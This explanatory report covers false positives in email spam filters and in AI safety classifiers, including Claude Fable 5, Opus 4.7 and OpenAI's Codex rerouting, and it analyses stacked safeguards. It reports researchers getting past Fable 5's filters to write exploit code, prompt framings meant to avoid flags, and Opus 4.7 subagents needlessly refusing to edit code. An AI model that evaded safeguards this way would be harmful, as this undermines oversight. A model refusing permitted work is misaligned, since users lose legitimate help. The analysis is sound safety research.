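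SpamAssassin's developers had known about the flaw for more than a year. In jmason.ie's *SAY2K10 Doh* (2010), one of them wrote that after a user, Lee Maguire, noticed it, he fixed it in the development version but forgot to copy the fix into the stable version that most people ran, and nobody else noticed. He added that an automated procedure had given the rule its high score. SpamAssassin sets scores by testing its rules on a large collection of sorted mail, and in the years before 2010 hardly any genuine message carried a date from the next decade. The rule would therefore have looked like an excellent sign of spam, no matter how much of that old mail it was tested on.

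The project released a correction at about 19:00 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on 1 January, according to O'Shea (2010), in *NOTICE*, so the official repair took less than a day. Operators still had to install it, and Romero wrote three days later that the update tool did not always work for him. Commercial filtering appliances also used SpamAssassin's rules, and a post signed steve (2010), *SpamAssassin Problems*, predicted that they would wrongly block mail for weeks while their makers updated them. A sender whose mail was blocked by one of these appliances could do little, because the recipient's organisation had to fix the filter.

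### Exchange Online, 2025 and 2026

Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, has quarantined legitimate mail several times since the start of 2025. Because Microsoft runs the filter centrally, it can correct a rule for every customer at once, without waiting for thousands of operators to install an update.

On 21 March 2025, Microsoft was investigating a bug that wrongly quarantined mail. BornCity's *EX1038119* (2025) told administrators that their organisation's settings were not the cause. On 1 May, Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status (5 degradations at 2025-05-01 09:15)* (2025) reproduced a Microsoft status list, which warned that Microsoft might be quarantining mail from Gmail accounts as spam. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* (2026) attributed that error to a machine-learning model.

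In September 2025, Microsoft's filter misread web addresses that contained another address, a common format for links that pass through a tracking or security service. Cybersecurity News reported that users could not open these links in their email or in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, and that the filter quarantined some messages. Administrators also received false alerts that a user had clicked on a potentially malicious link, which could make it look as if an employee had made a mistake.

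The February 2026 error lasted longer, just over seven and a half days. In its final notice for *EX1227432* (2026), Microsoft put the start at 00:26 UTC on 5 February and the end at 14:00 on 12 February. The company had updated a rule about web addresses to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing. The new rule also flagged legitimate addresses, and Exchange Online quarantined messages that contained them. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (2026), published during the error, reported that it affected both sending and receiving.

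Correcting the rule did not immediately release the mail. According to IBTimes UK, some messages were still in quarantine on 11 February. Microsoft released the last of them the next day and told customers that everything the error had caught should now have reached its recipients. This was a much better outcome than in the Verizon case, where the provider had nothing to release because it had never accepted the messages. But a message can lose its value while it waits, as an invitation to a meeting on 6 February would by the 12th.

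In its notice, Microsoft referred only to "some users" and gave no count of messages or customers, so nobody outside the company can work out a false-positive rate from it. The length of the fault doesn't show how many people it affected, either.

An earlier error in Exchange Online was much easier to notice. BleepingComputer's *Microsoft disables bad spam rule flagging all sent emails as junk* described a faulty rule that marked outgoing mail as spam. Some organisations had set the service to send administrators a copy of any outgoing message that looked like spam, because such a message could mean that someone had taken over an employee's account. The faulty rule flooded those administrators' inboxes with copies.

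### Gmail's overloaded spam checks, January 2026

On 24 January 2026, Gmail's spam filter failed to check some mail. Although Google's early status messages mentioned "misclassification of emails", the filter was not blocking good mail by mistake.

Google's report, *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026), traces the failure to a temporary error in a system that analyses incoming messages. Other parts of Gmail automatically retried failed checks, which is usually sensible, but this time the retries overloaded the spam checks, causing more failures and more retries. Engineers ended the problem after 4 hours and 53 minutes by adding capacity, switching off some functions and limiting the retries.

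Some messages carried a banner warning that Gmail had not scanned them for spam, unverified senders or harmful software. Advertising and social-media mail lacked its usual labels, and some messages arrived late, usually by ten minutes or less. Google said it lost no mail.

Automated monitoring alerted Google's engineers ten minutes after the problem began, because a failed check produces an error that a computer can count. Google posted its first public notice about three and a half hours after the start. In February, Exchange Online's filter produced no such error, because a rule that wrongly marks a message as phishing runs the same way as one that marks it correctly.

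Google delivered unscanned mail with a warning and asked users to be careful, instead of holding it all until the filter recovered. Holding it would have kept out more spam and malware but delayed everyone's legitimate messages for hours.

### Why Gmail lets some spam through

Gmail makes a similar choice when its filter is working normally. Bursztein explained that its users really don't want to miss an important message, but don't mind spending a second or two getting rid of spam if it doesn't happen too often. Google therefore accepted 0.1% of spam in the inbox to keep misplaced good mail down to 0.05%.

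At those rates, someone who receives 40 wanted messages and 40 pieces of spam a day would have one wanted message go to the spam folder about every 50 days, and one piece of spam reach the inbox about every 25. Deleting the spam takes a moment. The harm from the misplaced message depends on what it was and whether the recipient ever opens the spam folder. If they never do, the message goes unread and, unlike with a bounced message, the sender gets no notice.

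Gmail tries to make its mistakes easier to spot. According to Bursztein, it puts a red banner on each message in the spam folder that explains in simple terms why the message is there. A recipient who knows the sender can see that the reason is wrong and move the message back to the inbox.

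## What have false positives cost users of AI models?

False positives have denied users of AI models some answers, made others worse, wasted users' time, and hindered some medical and security work that the models could have helped with. The evidence comes from developers' announcements and users' complaints, which don't provide a total. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, because the company said from the start that the model's filters would block some harmless requests and later reported what it changed.

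### The launch of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of the filters, went to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers for three subjects. The first was cybersecurity, because the model could make attacks much easier and cheaper. The second was biology and chemistry, where it might help someone make a weapon. The third was distillation, which is collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model that its makers could release without adequate safeguards.

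When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, though that average includes users who never ask about these subjects. It admitted that the filters were "still stricter than would be ideal" and promised to reduce false positives after launch. Fable 5 also had hidden limits on requests about developing advanced AI models. Anthropic soon apologised for these limits and agreed to make them visible. It told Fortune (2026) that further changes might cause users to see more false positives.

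### The safety margin and the four cyber categories

Anthropic made the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution, much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A wide margin catches harmful requests that the classifier scores too low, and it also gives some protection against jailbreaks. According to Anthropic, many jailbreaks get only a small range of normally blocked requests past the filter. With a wide margin, those requests are likely to be harmless anyway.

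Anthropic later published the four categories of cybersecurity work that Fable 5's classifiers were trained to tell apart. "Dual use" describes work that can benefit both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | What the filter was meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can better control who has access |
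| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The programmer's request to find vulnerabilities in her own company's code could have fallen into either dual-use category. It was low-risk and might get through if other models could find the same flaw, but the filter was supposed to block it if only Fable 5 could. She couldn't know which applied, because she was asking in order to find out what flaws the code had.

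Penetration testers attack a company's systems with its permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Anthropic classed this work as high-risk and intentionally stopped the model from helping with it. It acknowledged that whether the work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation.

### Almost all biology

The biology filter was blunter. Anthropic wrote in August that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 "with almost all biology queries blocked".

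Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure that this was enough, because it worried about well-funded attackers and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 did better than sophisticated, specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapy. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

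It is hard to draw a narrower line in biology because legitimate research often involves dangerous material. Anthropic pointed out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. Besides laboratory research, the filter at launch also caught people who wanted help understanding their symptoms or a blood test.

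### Suspension in June and stricter filters in July

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became available, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. They returned 19 days later, on 1 July.

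The suspension was an outage rather than a false positive, since it didn't depend on what anyone asked, but it led to more false positives. The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's filters. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company concluded that the Amazon researchers had only reached into the safety margin and that the work was routine defence.

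Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. These extra false positives came from closing a gap that, by the company's own account, offered attackers nothing special. Anthropic probably had little choice, because it developed the classifier with the government while the export controls were still in force. A developer under that kind of pressure can easily show that it has blocked a known technique, whereas showing that the technique was harmless takes longer and may not persuade anyone.

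### Fewer blocks in August and September

Anthropic achieved the 85% drop in biology-related fallbacks by narrowing the biology filter on 7 August. People could now expect far fewer fallbacks when they asked about lab results, symptoms or school biology, and Fable 5 could help healthcare professionals with more clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

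The cybersecurity filter improved on 1 September with Fable 5.1, which anyone could use to find vulnerabilities in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The filters still redirected requests to do penetration testing, write exploits or find flaws in compiled programs. Outsiders can often obtain a compiled program without its source code, and Anthropic considers searching compiled programs for flaws more typical of attackers.

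In its introduction, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives. It later says users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These measures differ because interventions also include correct blocks. Some of the reduction came from the new permission to look for vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 contains a more direct test. The company sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and used another model to pick out purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic had kept a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking. Defenders therefore had to choose between the strongest publicly available Claude model and one with fewer mistaken blocks.

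The filters caused most of this, rather than the model's own refusals. In a separate test without the production filters or any added instructions, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless but sensitive requests.

In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, the founder of a company that routes requests among models said his users already wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

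### Complaints about Opus 4.7

Before Fable 5, users made similar complaints about Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026 and promoted for difficult programming. That month, users filed more than 30 reports on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults, saying that Claude Code had wrongly flagged them for violating Anthropic's usage policy. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* summarised the reports. The blocked work included computational structural biology, cybersecurity teaching material and prompts in Russian.

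Many programmers used Opus 4.7 through Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, Cursor replied to complaints by saying that the cybersecurity filter on Opus 4.7 was stricter than the one on Opus 4.6. A project that had worked on the old model could therefore fail on the new one. Cursor said it had no influence over the filter and suggested switching to Opus 4.6 or another company's model.

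Some complaints about Opus 4.7 were not about a filter. Programmers also reported that Claude Code's subagents, the helpers it assigns to parts of a job, would read a few files and then decline to edit them. rentierdigital.xyz's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* traced this to three sentences that Anthropic's software added whenever the model opened a file. If the blogger was right, the model had misunderstood an instruction, so these cases were refusals by the model rather than blocks by a filter. The blog counted hundreds of such reports, compared with the 30 or so about policy violations, so combining them would greatly overstate the filter's effect.

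Thirty reports show that the filter blocked work far from its purpose. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* lists only prohibited and high-risk cybersecurity work as targets. The reports can't show how often the filter was wrong.

### OpenAI's rerouting in Codex

OpenAI introduced similar filters in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming agent, Codex. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity under its risk framework. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate an attack but was taking precautions.

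OpenAI acknowledged that restrictions of this kind had "historically created friction for good-faith work". According to the guide *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's documentation and users' reports, when a classifier detected signs of suspicious activity, Codex sent the whole request to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker hacking skills. After repeated flags, it could send all of an account's requests there until the user verified their identity or OpenAI lifted the restriction.

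A few false positives could therefore affect later work that had nothing to do with security. Users on GitHub reported dozens of mistaken flags. Login code, browser cookies and network protocols often seemed to cause them, presumably because attackers work with the same things. But in April, one user reported being flagged while tidying up the user interface of their own program, with no security-related prompts. An OpenAI collaborator said the report would help tune the classifier.

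OpenAI can also cut off companies that build products on its models. If suspicious traffic from an organisation passes a set threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke that organisation's access to the models concerned. The organisation's requests then fail with the error code "cyber_policy".

### Lost and weaker answers

The simplest harm from a false positive is that the user gets no answer. In *Claude opus 4.7*, a fault report on Cursor's forum, a user described getting a policy error after asking the model to change a setting from true to false. Another example in the report was a request to write "Hello, world!", the traditional first exercise for beginners. The error became more frequent even when the user repeated the same prompt. Cursor explained such cases by saying that the filter reads the whole conversation and the project's code, so a block may be triggered by text the user wrote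 on an earlier day or didn't write at all.

Users can also lose legitimate help because a rule is too broad, even when the classifier applies it correctly. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, November 2026) reported that developers could not get help with games that clients had commissioned, and that Anthropic offered no exemption. One complaint called the restriction a "blanket category rule".

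With a fallback, the user gets an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic argued that this is "a far better experience" than no answer, and for a quick question it often is. But the company also said that Fable 5's lead over its other models grew with the length and complexity of the task, so users lose the most from a fallback on the jobs they chose Fable 5 for. In cybersecurity, Anthropic found that the filters made Fable 5.1 perform almost the same as Opus 4.8, so users lose nearly all of the stronger model's advantage.

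The weaker model may cause its own problems. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* warned that GPT-5.2 was slower to respond after rerouting and refused more security-related requests, so a user who got past the filter's block could still be refused. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic also charges separately for the fallback answer, at the weaker model's rates, and gives a credit for the cost of having that model reprocess the conversation.

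### Interrupted tasks and time spent on workarounds

A block does more damage when a model is working alone through a long task. A chat user can rephrase a blocked question within seconds, but an agent may stop at the twentieth step while its user is asleep. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026) reported that in the worst cases flags had blocked Codex's assigned goals entirely.

The filters also intervened in Anthropic's own tests. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer, Anthropic gave Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 a zero for any task in which this happened. It did the same for Fable 5 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, where Fable 5 scored 17.1% and Opus 5 scored 26.9%. Anthropic said the interventions had probably lowered Fable's results. It didn't say how many tasks the filters had stopped, and Opus 5 was also a newer model, so the filters may explain only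 a small part of the gap. But a company choosing an agent for ordinary computer and office tasks like these would care whether it finished them, whatever the cause.

Users also spend time trying to avoid further blocks. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* advised programmers to put a defensive purpose at the start of each request. For example, they should ask Codex to review a login module for weaknesses "so we can fix them before release" rather than ask it to find vulnerabilities. It also suggested adding a file to each project stating that all security code was for defence, checking the logs to see which model had answered, and reporting mistakes to OpenAI. These steps don't improve the program itself. They are also not a very satisfying remedy, because an attacker can type the same reassurances, and a filter that accepts them will let more attackers through.

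Reporting a false positive may help future users without fixing the job that was interrupted. One user reported that a flag had disrupted their work on an entry for Kaggle, which runs data-science competitions. According to SC Media, some users of Opus 4.7 had applied for and received approval for their cybersecurity work, but the filter didn't recognise it when they used the model through Anthropic's programming interface.

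### Blocked medical and defensive work

Some false positives affect the people the filters are meant to protect. Codex flagged programmers for checking how their software stored passwords and other secrets, for assessing a publicly reported vulnerability in a component they used, and for writing a fuzz harness, a tool that feeds unusual input to a program to find faults. All three are standard ways to keep attackers out. If a flag delays this work, the software stays vulnerable longer, while an attacker who already knows about a flaw may not need the model's help.

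Fable 5's launch filter affected patients' questions and clinicians' work for 59 days, though the model was available for only about 40 of those days. Researchers in virology and drug development had to wait longer. At launch, Anthropic expected to admit some of them to a special access programme within weeks, but by 1 September it had enrolled only the first participants.

The losses in these accounts are mostly delay, annoyance and worse help. None of the accounts describes a patient being harmed or a break-in caused by a block. These losses are much milder than those from McAfee's 2010 error, when hospitals postponed operations, partly because a blocked user can usually turn to another model. A weaker answer about a blood test could still mislead someone, but it would be very hard to show afterwards that Fable 5 would have given a better one.

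### Was the alternative worse?

Anthropic defended its filter by saying that waiting for much better biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by "weeks or months" for everyone. Because misuse of biology could be catastrophic, it preferred to block too much at first and narrow the filter later.

The estimated delay looks realistic, since the biology update arrived 59 days after launch and the cybersecurity update took 12 weeks. During that time, a novelist or an accountant could use Fable 5 and might never trigger a filter. A biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 was, in most respects, no worse off than if Anthropic had released nothing. Delaying the launch might not have produced the same improvements, because the company planned to use records of real traffic to find its false positives.

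This defence is weaker for someone who gave Fable 5 a long task and lost it to a block halfway through. Without the release, that person would have used Opus 4.8 from the start and might have finished. The defence also doesn't cover the routine coding that the July classifier flagged, because Anthropic had already released the model with a narrower filter and then widened it. It fits Opus 4.7 poorly too, because that model's filter blocked work that programmers had been doing without trouble on Opus 4.6. They could go back, but they would lose the improvements they had upgraded for.

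### The release pause of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. It had found them "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage.

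CyberScoop's article confused the release pause with another decision in the same essay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) made clear that the six-week delay in CyberScoop's headline applies to training a new model. The release pause depends on the classifiers and has no fixed length.

Amodei's wording suggests that missed misuse worried the company more than false positives did. If the classifiers' only fault had been blocking too much, Anthropic could have released the models anyway and refined the filters later, as it did with Fable 5. But an unreliable classifier can also lead to more false positives, because a developer can compensate for missed misuse by widening the safety margin. The more dangerous the model, the wider the margin has to be, and at some point the filter would block so much ordinary work that the model would be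 of little use to many customers. A pause avoids those false positives, but it also keeps the model from people whose requests the filter would never have blocked.

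## How do false positives add up across layers?

Adding a filter usually raises the share of harmless requests that get blocked, because a request has to pass every layer. The size of the increase depends on how much the filters' mistakes overlap. If two filters wrongly block exactly the same requests, together they block no more harmless requests than one would alone, but if they never wrongly block the same request, the total is the sum of their separate false positives.

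### The combined rate for one request

The combined false-positive rate of several layers lies between the highest rate of any single layer and the sum of all the layers' rates (or 100%, if the sum is higher). It is lowest when the strictest layer blocks every harmless request that the others block, and highest when no two layers block the same harmless request.

Between these limits is the case where the layers are independent, which means that a wrong block by one layer doesn't make a wrong block by another more or less likely. A harmless request then gets through all *n* layers with probability (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ), so:

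combined rate = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

For two layers, a correlation *ρ* can account for overlapping mistakes. It is 0 when the layers are independent and rises towards 1 as they block more of the same requests:

combined rate = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂ − *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Two layers that each block 0.5% of harmless requests have a combined rate of 0.9975% if they are independent, about 0.75% if *ρ* is 0.5, and 0.5% if *ρ* is 1. The highest possible rate is 1%, so when mistakes are rare, independence is close to the worst case and the simple formula gives a sensibly cautious estimate. But the formula assumes that each layer behaves the same way in the stack as it did alone, which isn't always true.

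Developers often don't know *ρ* because they have tested each layer separately. Doctors who combine diagnostic tests have the same problem. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls independence the simplest assumption when studies have evaluated each test in isolation, but also a strong one.

*CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots, applied the formula for independent filters to seven layers. Using estimates based on published research, it calculated a combined false positive rate of 7.8%, which it called unacceptable for a public service. The rate fell to about 2.6% with some design changes, such as letting a flag from a single layer raise a risk score without blocking the request. Both rates are estimates rather than measurements.

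### From one request to a whole session

Small rates also add up over time. Suppose three independent layers each wrongly block 0.5% of harmless requests. Together they wrongly block 1 − 0.995³, or about 1.5%. If a session contains 50 independent harmless requests, the chance of at least one wrong block is 1 − 0.995¹⁵⁰, or about 53%.

| Harmless requests in the session | Chance of a wrong block with one layer | Chance with three layers |
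|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 14% |
| 50 | 22% | 53% |
| 200 | 63% | 95% |

Real requests in one session are not independent, because they usually concern the same subject, come from the same person and involve the same files. If a classifier scores the whole conversation, as one apparently did in Loukides's old session, whatever caused one block is still there for the next request.

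For a given rate per request, this clustering means that fewer sessions have a wrong block, but the affected sessions have more of them. In the example, sessions average 0.75 wrong blocks with or without clustering. If all the wrong blocks fell on the 10% of sessions closest to a sensitive subject, about 10% of sessions would be affected instead of 53%, but each would have seven or eight wrong blocks. The typical user would be better off than the formula that assumes independence predicts, and someone who works on computer security every day would be much worse off.

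*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured this kind of growth in an AI agent that stores facts from long conversations and retrieves ten of them to answer each question. One filter judged each retrieved memory separately and dropped any that an attacker might have planted. The experiment had no attacker, so every drop was a false alarm. The filter dropped only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. If the drops had been independent, about 20% of questions would have been affected. The drops clustered somewhat, perhaps because memories retrieved for the same question tend to resemble each other.

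Losing a memory didn't noticeably hurt the answers. Accuracy was 0.6 percentage points higher with the filter than without it (95% confidence interval −2.6 to +3.8). An agent that loses one memory out of ten may not have needed it, whereas a user whose whole request is blocked gets nothing from the main model.

Bhowmik also combined this filter with three others and again found no detectable loss of accuracy. But two of the four never blocked anything, so the experiment was an easy test of stacking. The extra computing did add up, with the two filters that used a language model increasing the text processed by 1.5% and 3.0% separately and by 4.5% together.

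### Seven safeguards around one model

The formulas can fail badly when one layer changes what another layer receives. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and gave it harmless prompts. They tested each safeguard alone, then all seven together.

Five of the safeguards were filters in the usual sense. Two checked for statistically odd text, one was a classifier, and two were probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity instead of its words. The sixth safeguard was an added instruction that primed the model to refuse harmful requests. The seventh, an aggregator, scrambled some characters in four copies of the prompt, collected the model's answers and followed the majority.

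Alotaibi and Ahmed counted a false refusal whenever a filter blocked a harmless prompt or the model refused to answer it. They used 100 harmless prompts written to match a set of harmful ones, and 400 from OR-Bench, a collection designed to expose needless refusals. Both sets are harder than ordinary traffic.

| | 100 matched prompts | 400 OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna with no safeguards | 8% | 16% |
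| Strictest single safeguard | 39% | 86% |
| Predicted from the separate tests | 60% | 90% |
| Predicted if the safeguards were independent | 81% | 97% |
| Measured with all seven together | 83% | 99.5% |

The 60% prediction counts every prompt that went unanswered in at least one test of a single safeguard. It is well below the figure that assumes the safeguards act independently, because they often stopped the same prompts. A developer who had tested each safeguard separately and checked the overlap would have expected 60%.

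The assembled stack refused those 60 prompts and 23 more that no safeguard had refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the two safeguards that alter the process instead of just blocking. The priming instruction makes the model more cautious and the aggregator gives it scrambled text, so together they can produce a refusal that neither causes separately. The study didn't isolate this effect, but removing the classifier left the refusal rate at 82%, so most of the extra refusals didn't depend on the classifier.

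Each safeguard's separate rate includes the eight prompts that Vicuna refuses without any safeguard, so the formula counts them seven times, and its 81% is too high for comparison. Counting them once gives about 68%, assuming that every safeguard's refusals include those eight. With only 100 prompts, the measured 83% is statistically indistinguishable from 81%, but it is clearly above 68%.

*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger interaction in an agent that used tools for office and travel tasks. The agent completed 80% of 40 harmless tasks without defences, but only 5% with one stack of four defences. When the stack was split into two pairs and each was tested separately, the agent completed 57.5% of the tasks with one pair and 50% with the other. Even if the two pairs had caused extra failures on entirely different tasks, the agent should still have completed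 about 27.5% with the full stack, so adding the pairs' separate effects does not explain the drop to 5%.

The researchers traced 30 of the 38 failed tasks to interactions between the defences. One defence could remove information that another needed to approve an action, or add markers that corrupted a file's identifier. Fixing these interactions raised completion to 35%. A different stack, with only two defences, completed 77.5% of the tasks, almost as many as the undefended agent. The choice of defences therefore mattered at least as much as their number.

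Most classifiers around commercial models score text without rewriting it, so they have fewer ways to interfere with each other. But Anthropic sometimes adds instructions to a prompt when a classifier flags it, which resembles the priming instruction in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack. A developer can find such interactions only by running harmless requests through the complete system.

### Why a filter set to 1% blocked 26%

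The filters' individual false positive rates were also much higher than Alotaibi and Ahmed had intended. They set the thresholds of four filters so that each would block about 1% of a collection of 805 general instructions. One of the probes blocked 1.8% of that collection, but 26% of the matched harmless prompts and 15% of the OR-Bench prompts.

A threshold fixes the false-positive rate only for text like the text used to set it. The probes had partly learned to recognise subject or style instead of harm. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, the stricter probe scored the harmful one higher 93% of the time. But given one prompt from each of two harmless collections, it scored the prompt from the same collection higher 79% of the time, when the figure should be about 50% for a filter that responds only to harm. The other probe separated the two harmless collections better (87%) than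 it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones (64%).

This affects the formulas too, because each *p* applies only to a particular kind of traffic. Three filters that each block 1% of general questions may block far more of a toxicologist's questions, and they may all do so for the same reason.

The choice of models limits what the study shows. Alotaibi and Ahmed deliberately used a weak model because they also wanted to study how safeguards fail, so they needed safeguards that sometimes fail. When they repeated the test with Llama-2-7b-chat, another small model from 2023, the model alone refused half of the matched prompts and 88% of the OR-Bench prompts. With the safeguards added, it refused every prompt in both sets, which made the comparison between predicted and measured rates useless. A leading model of late 2026 is very unlikely to refuse 83% of any set of harmless prompts. But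 the finding that separate tests can underestimate how often the whole stack refuses harmless prompts may still apply.

### How much protection another layer adds

More false positives might be worth accepting if each new layer caught many requests that would otherwise succeed. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this with 647 harmful requests and Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. Karne worded each request in three ways, from indirect to blunt, and recorded which versions the model answered. Karne then ran the same requests through seven filters, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts.

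At that threshold, every filter was 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request that the model would have refused anyway as one it answered. With the indirect wording, for example, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the requests that the model refused but 4% of those it answered. The model and the filters shared a weakness, since both treated blunt wording as a sign of harm.

Stacking the filters didn't help much. Karne looked at 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more mildly. The best single filter missed 153 of them. The best pair missed 108, but its combined false-positive rate was 1.8%, close to the 1.99% expected from two independent filters at 1% each. When Karne adjusted the best single filter so that it also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, it missed 116, only eight more than the pair.

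With the total false-positive rate held to 1%, blocking a request when either of two filters flagged it never worked better than using the best single filter. All seven filters together missed 184 requests that should have been blocked, because each had to be made more lenient to keep the total down. The filters wrongly flagged mostly different requests, so their false positives nearly added up, but their correct detections overlapped.

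A filter that catches requests the model would refuse anyway still provides a backup if a user gets past the model's training, so Karne's argument that such catches add nothing is too strong. The experiment also used only single requests in English, though the main results held for a second model, Qwen3-32B. Still, the experiment shows that a filter's overall detection rate is a poor guide to what it adds to a stack.

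Retraining one filter worked much better than adding others. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on both harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings. With the threshold still set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, the filter's detection rate for indirectly worded harmful requests that the model answered rose from 24% to 89%. But the retrained filter also flagged 9.4% of harmless prompts containing violent words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, up from 0.4%. Further training halved that figure but made the filter worse at catching some kinds of persuasive wording.

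### Sending suspicious requests to a second check

A developer can avoid much of the build-up by letting a cheap check escalate a request without blocking it. A stronger check then makes the decision. A harmless request is blocked only if both checks get it wrong:

combined rate = share of harmless requests escalated × share of those that the stronger check blocks

If the lightweight check escalates 10% of harmless requests and the stronger one blocks 0.5% of those, the combined false positive rate is 0.05%. If either check could block a request on its own, the rate would be at least 10%.

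Medicine has long used this arrangement. In HIV testing, according to *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a highly sensitive test usually comes first and a highly specific one confirms the positive results. The confirming test can be slower and more expensive because only some patients need it.

The drawback of requiring both checks to flag a request before blocking it is that a harmful request has to get past only one of them. If each independently catches 95% of harmful requests, together they catch about 90%. The lightweight first check therefore has to be oversensitive, and the stronger second check has to make different mistakes. Overlapping false positives keep the combined false positive rate down when either check can block, but push it up when both must agree, because the stronger check repeats errors it was supposed to correct.

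Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), instead used one classifier for requests and another for answers, either of which could block an exchange. The company trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and what to forbid. An early prototype blocked about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical.

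The improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), noted that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. A version with different rules, covering a broader set of weapons, had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds sensibly for a two-layer system by trying different combinations and limiting the false-positive rate of the whole system, instead of giving each classifier its own limit.

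Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four versions of Anthropic's system on real traffic.

| System | Share of traffic blocked | Computing cost, with the older design as 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 0.036% | 27.8 |
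| Probe, then a stronger classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The largest drop in blocks came from replacing two separate classifiers with one that reads an answer together with the request that led to it. This roughly halved the share of traffic blocked but cost 50% more to run. Two-stage checking then made the system much cheaper to run and left the share of traffic blocked almost unchanged. The first, cheap classifier escalated about 10% of traffic, and the system blocked roughly one in 280 of those exchanges.

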